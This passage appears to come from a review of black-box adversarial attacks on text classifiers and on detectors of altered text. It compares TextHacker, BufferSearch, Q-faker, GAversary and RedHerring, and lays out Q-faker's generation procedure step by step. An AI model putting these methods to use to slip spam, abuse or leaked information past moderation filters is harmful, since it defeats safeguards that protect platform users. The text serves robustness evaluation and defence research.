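| IMDB | 2,000 | 77.0% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 2,000 | 65.8% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 57.1% | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 2,000 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
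| SNLI | 500 | 57.2% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| MultiNLI | 500 | 58.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

These success rates are much lower than those implied by Ye and colleagues' results, even though the classification budget is twice as large. The likely reason is that Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word instead of 50. The supply of candidates also mattered a great deal in the 2020 comparison of search methods.

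These attacks use most of their queries to repair the text after it already fools the classifier. In the 2020 attack, the first step needs at most about 65 queries for a 215-word review, one for each word it may replace. At that point about 20% of the words have changed, and the remaining steps reduce this to about 3%. TextHacker's weights also mainly reduce the number of changed words. On IMDB, they raised its success rate only from 79.6% to 81.5%, but cut the share of changed words from 6.2% to 3.4%. An attacker who doesn't mind clumsy text, such as someone posting abuse, could stop after the first step and avoid nearly all the queries.

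TextHacker also beat two attacks that use scores, the genetic attack and the particle swarm, on IMDB. This doesn't show that scores are of little use, because those two attacks use many queries on large populations. With a population of only four, the genetic attack succeeded on 88.2% of reviews, though it changed 9.4% of the words. The comparison also leaves out TextFooler, which needs far fewer queries than either.

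On Amazon's live service, TextHacker succeeded on 15 of the 20 reviews and the other two attacks on 13 each, a difference too small to mean much. Yu and colleagues also had 20 volunteers read 20 altered film reviews from each attack. The volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment 84.5% of the time for TextHacker and 79.0% for the 2020 attack. The researchers conclude that TextHacker's changes are harder for people to detect, but they asked about sentiment and similarity, not whether anything looked altered. In one review, both rival attacks replaced "heroine" with "smack", apparently as a synonym for heroin.

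### Learning from earlier queries

An attacker with many texts can use what they learned from attacking the first ones on the rest. Li and Yang record every query, successful or not, and train a simple model to predict which words are worth changing in the next text. They also note which direction in the embedding space lowered the classifier's confidence most, and try synonyms in that direction first.

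Li and Yang report that this reduces the number of queries by a factor of 3 to 30. For a search like TextFooler's, the number fell by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.8, from 1,134 to 404 on IMDB, from 827 to 471 on Yelp and from 357 to 188 on AG's News. The factor of 30 comes from the genetic attack, where the average on IMDB fell from 6,493 to 212. But Li and Yang took the figure of 6,493 from another paper and ran their own variant with a population of about five, so much of the saving may come from the smaller population.

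BufferSearch saves queries when choosing synonyms. It stores how much each replacement lowered the classifier's confidence in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, it takes the synonym about 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark, and tests only those whose record is significantly better. To decide this, it uses Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

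Here m and s² are the mean and variance of the drop in confidence, and n is the number of past trials, each calculated separately for the synonym and the benchmark. A large t means the synonym's better record is unlikely to be luck.

Lv and colleagues report that their attack uses 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average, and the nine experiments in their table confirm this. The attack succeeded about as often as TextFooler, but it still used 502 queries per IMDB review against BERT, partly because it has to rank the words of each new text. Both methods reduce the number of queries but still need confidence scores, so the first obstacle remains.

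### Candidates prepared in advance

An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on transfer, and synonym attacks usually transfer poorly. BufferSearch altered one-sentence film reviews to fool a convolutional network, and reduced its accuracy from 78.0% to 1.5%. The same texts reduced BERT's accuracy only from 90.4% to 85.7%. One reason may be that synonym attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the text only just fools the first model.

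Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul (2021), in *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models*, generated texts without querying the target or tailoring them to any one target. They trained their own small language model on fewer than 10,000 texts from the same task, or a similar one, and used it to find the three most important words in a sentence. Their program then tried 600 random combinations of synonyms, kept the 350 most fluent results, and selected up to 20 that were most similar to the original.

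How well this works depends on whether the attacker can submit one candidate or all 20. On short film reviews, where BERT was 92.1% accurate, a single candidate lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on average. When the attack succeeded if any of the 20 was misclassified, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. On MultiNLI, the drops were 21.1 and 56.7 points. The larger figure in each pair assumes up to 20 queries, or at least 20 chances to post the text.

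Chauhan and colleagues say that their attack lowered accuracy on MultiNLI more than 15 times as much as earlier methods did. This holds for the average candidate, but TextFooler improves a text gradually, so the average of its first 20 attempts includes intermediate versions that aren't its final output. If only the best of the 20 counts, TextFooler lowered accuracy by 26.6 points, about half as much as the new attack.

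Some of the drop may also come from edits that changed the correct label. Three judges gave the original label to only 80% of the altered MultiNLI texts. Without a figure for unaltered texts, it's unclear how much of the disagreement the attack caused, but the remaining 20% is close to the 21-point drop for a single candidate. One of the paper's examples changes "This is so bad" to "This is so wicked", which the classifiers labelled positive, as would be correct if "wicked" were slang.

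### Q-faker's single attempt

Q-faker goes further, with one text and one attempt. It needs no scores, labels or training data from the target, although the attacker must know what task the target performs. It works as follows:

1. **Train a surrogate.** The attacker takes GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and adds a single layer with about 1,000 parameters that classifies text. This layer learns from a different dataset for the same task. To attack a filter trained on SpamAssassin, for example, the attacker trains the surrogate on Enron.
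2. **Keep half the text.** The program keeps the first half of the original and has GPT-2 write a continuation until the text is as long as before.
3. **Guide the continuation.** Before each new word, the program calculates how to change GPT-2's internal state h so that the surrogate makes a larger error L. It moves the state a small step in that direction, h + 0.06 × ∇L/‖∇L‖, and repeats this ten times.
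4. **Choose the word.** It combines GPT-2's normal probability for each word with the guided one, and picks the next word at random using the result.

The last step uses this formula, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p = p_normal^0.03 × p_guided^0.97

If a word has a normal probability of 10% and a guided probability of 30%, the formula gives about 29%, so the result depends almost entirely on the guided probability.

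The researchers tested Q-faker on eight of the Advbench datasets, with BERT as the target. The older attacks could query BERT, but no more than ten times per text. CT-GAT, a 2023 attack, uses a language model trained on 1.5 million altered texts and had the same limit. These are the success rates for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Average words | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | CT-GAT | Q-faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
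| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 22 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 54.6% |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 29 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 309 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Enron (spam) | 312 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

DeepWordBug's success rate ranged from 0% to 8.1% across the eight datasets, and TextFooler succeeded only on 0.2% of the offensive tweets. Q-faker had the highest success rate on every dataset except the offensive tweets, where CT-GAT, which had been trained on that dataset, did 2.7 percentage points better.

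### How much the ten-query limit decides

DeepWordBug and TextFooler both use about one query per word to rank the words in a text. The offensive tweets are the shortest texts in the test, and they average 14 words. With ten queries, neither attack can finish ranking the words of an average text in any of the eight datasets, let alone a 300-word email. DeepWordBug's few successes took between six and nine queries on average, so they probably came from unusually short texts.

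The older attacks do far better when they can make more queries. In Chen and colleagues' label-only tests, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack succeeded on most texts from the same two sensitive-information datasets, and BERT-Attack averaged no more than about 300 queries per text. Q-faker is therefore the better choice only for an attacker who can't make a few hundred queries.

The paper's appendix has a fairer test. The older attacks could query a BERT model without limit, and the researchers then gave the altered texts to a convolutional network that was trained on different data and that none of the attacks had queried.

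| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | CT-GAT | Q-faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-LB (reviews) | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| HSOL (offensive tweets) | 37.0% | 49.4% | 43.2% | 49.4% |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 4.9% | 17.7% | 11.2% | 23.5% |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 6.8% | 33.8% | 4.0% | 64.6% |

Q-faker still does best, but its lead over BERT-Attack is much smaller than in the main results, and on the tweets the two tie. DeepWordBug wasn't in this test.

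### What happens to the other half of the text

Q-faker's biggest weakness is that it discards half of what the attacker wanted to write. In an example the paper gives from the Enron emails, Q-faker turned "both frevert and whalley were part of enrons office of the chairman" into "both frevert and whalley were part of the same enrons group". The researchers present this as preserving the meaning, but the detail about the chairman's office is gone. If that detail made the sentence sensitive, the classifier was right to change its label, and someone trying to leak the information has failed.

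This may explain why the success rates vary so much. The replaced half of a 22-word sentence can easily contain everything that determined the label, while the first 150 words of a 300-word spam email usually still read like spam. The attack also works on language models that had no special training for the task. On the offensive tweets, it changed the labels from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 42% to 44% of the time, and the labels from a fourth 9% of the time. Some of the changed labels may be correct, though, because a tweet is no longer offensive if the insult was in the discarded half.

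It's also unclear how much the surrogate contributes. In a test on toxic comments, giving the guided probabilities more weight raised the success rate only slightly. Keeping less than half of the original text also raised it, but similarity to the original fell sharply. An obvious comparison would be to let GPT-2 finish each text without guidance. If that fooled the classifier nearly as often, the attack would mostly work by replacing the incriminating part of a text with something harmless.

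In a small human check, four people read 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. The paper's prose names these as FAS and HSOL, but its table has results for FAS and SpamAssassin. According to the table, the raters' accuracy fell only from 84% to 82% on FAS and from 97% to 94% on SpamAssassin, and they found the altered texts slightly more natural than the originals. They rated meaning preservation at 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5, just below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. The researchers say they chose the pairs at random and don't mention limiting them to texts that had fooled the classifier. The attack failed on about 95% of SpamAssassin texts, so most of the rated emails may have been failed attempts, and successful attacks probably changed the text more.

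Automatic scores for meaning preservation were less favourable, with an average similarity to the original of between 0.53 and 0.57 on toxic comments, offensive tweets and computer-written reviews. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared 166 of Q-faker's texts with BERT-Attack's and rated Q-faker's more natural by 102 to 64. For meaning preservation, the result was 84 to 82.

### A 2026 attack that still needs scores

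Research on attacks that need scores has continued. In June 2026, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady introduced GAversary in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. They describe this genetic attack as black-box because it needs only the model's output scores. It picks a word at random, uses up to four words on either side to find replacements that fit the context, and keeps the replacement that moves the scores furthest towards the wrong label.

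On one-sentence film reviews, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE lowered it to 36.5%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words and used 133 queries, compared with 13.7% and 63 for BAE. It succeeds more easily because it has no filter for part of speech or sentence similarity. In one review it replaced "dramatic" with "whopping". On AG's News it lowered BERT's accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

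The other attack in the comparison, A2T, used only 18 queries per film review. That count isn't comparable because A2T, as Singh and colleagues describe it, ranks words by gradients, which requires access to the model's parameters. They cite TextHoaxer and TextHacker but don't compare GAversary with either.

They suggest using GAversary to test models for finance, law or medicine before deployment, when extra queries don't matter and the altered texts needn't be realistic. This is a sensible use of an attack that needs scores, although a developer would also have the model's parameters.

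### Detecting altered texts

A service can also look for signs that someone has altered a text. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three such detectors:

- **WDR** removes each word in turn and records how the classifier's scores change. Removing a word that an attacker planted tends to weaken the wrong label, and a second model learns to recognise this pattern.
- **FGWS** replaces rare words with common synonyms. If the classifier's confidence in its label falls by more than 0.05, the detector reports an attack. It works because synonym attacks tend to introduce rare words.
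- **UAPAD** adds a fixed disturbance to the text's embeddings and reports an attack if the label changes. It works because many altered texts only just fool the classifier.

The researcher gave them equal numbers of unaltered texts and texts altered by PWWS, so guessing would be right half the time. The ranges below cover different target classifiers.

| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
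| AG's News | 92–94% | 89–92% | 91–94% |
| IMDB | 80–88% | 82–91% | 70–77% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 56–77% | 82–84% | 79–81% |

These figures would look much worse on a real website, where most texts are unaltered. Suppose one text in 1,000 is an attack and a detector is right 90% of the time on both attacks and unaltered texts. Among 100,000 texts, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

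Rusert shows that an attacker can cause more false alarms. RedHerring inserts words suggested by BERT next to the words that matter most to the classifier. It looks for an insertion that sets off the detector while the classifier still gives the correct label. Moderators who keep seeing alarms about correctly labelled posts may stop trusting the detector. The attack lowered the detectors' average accuracy by between 20 and 71 points, depending on the detector and dataset. A simple check of the classifier's confidence restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%. But RedHerring needs the confidence scores of both the classifier and the detector, and website operators have little reason to show either to outsiders.

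All three detectors examine one text at a time. The papers on query budgets consider a different kind of detection, in which a service notices a long series of similar queries. A service could do this by comparing each text with others from the same account, since TextFooler's successive versions often differ by a single word. An attacker might respond by spreading the queries over many accounts.

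Q-faker leaves no such series, so a service would have to recognise the altered text itself. The researchers tested this on Amazon reviews with a detector from the paper that introduced WDR. Its F1 score, out of 100, was 82.1 against BERT-Attack, 55.0 against TextFooler and 51.8 against Q-faker. The detector did almost as badly against TextFooler as against Q-faker.
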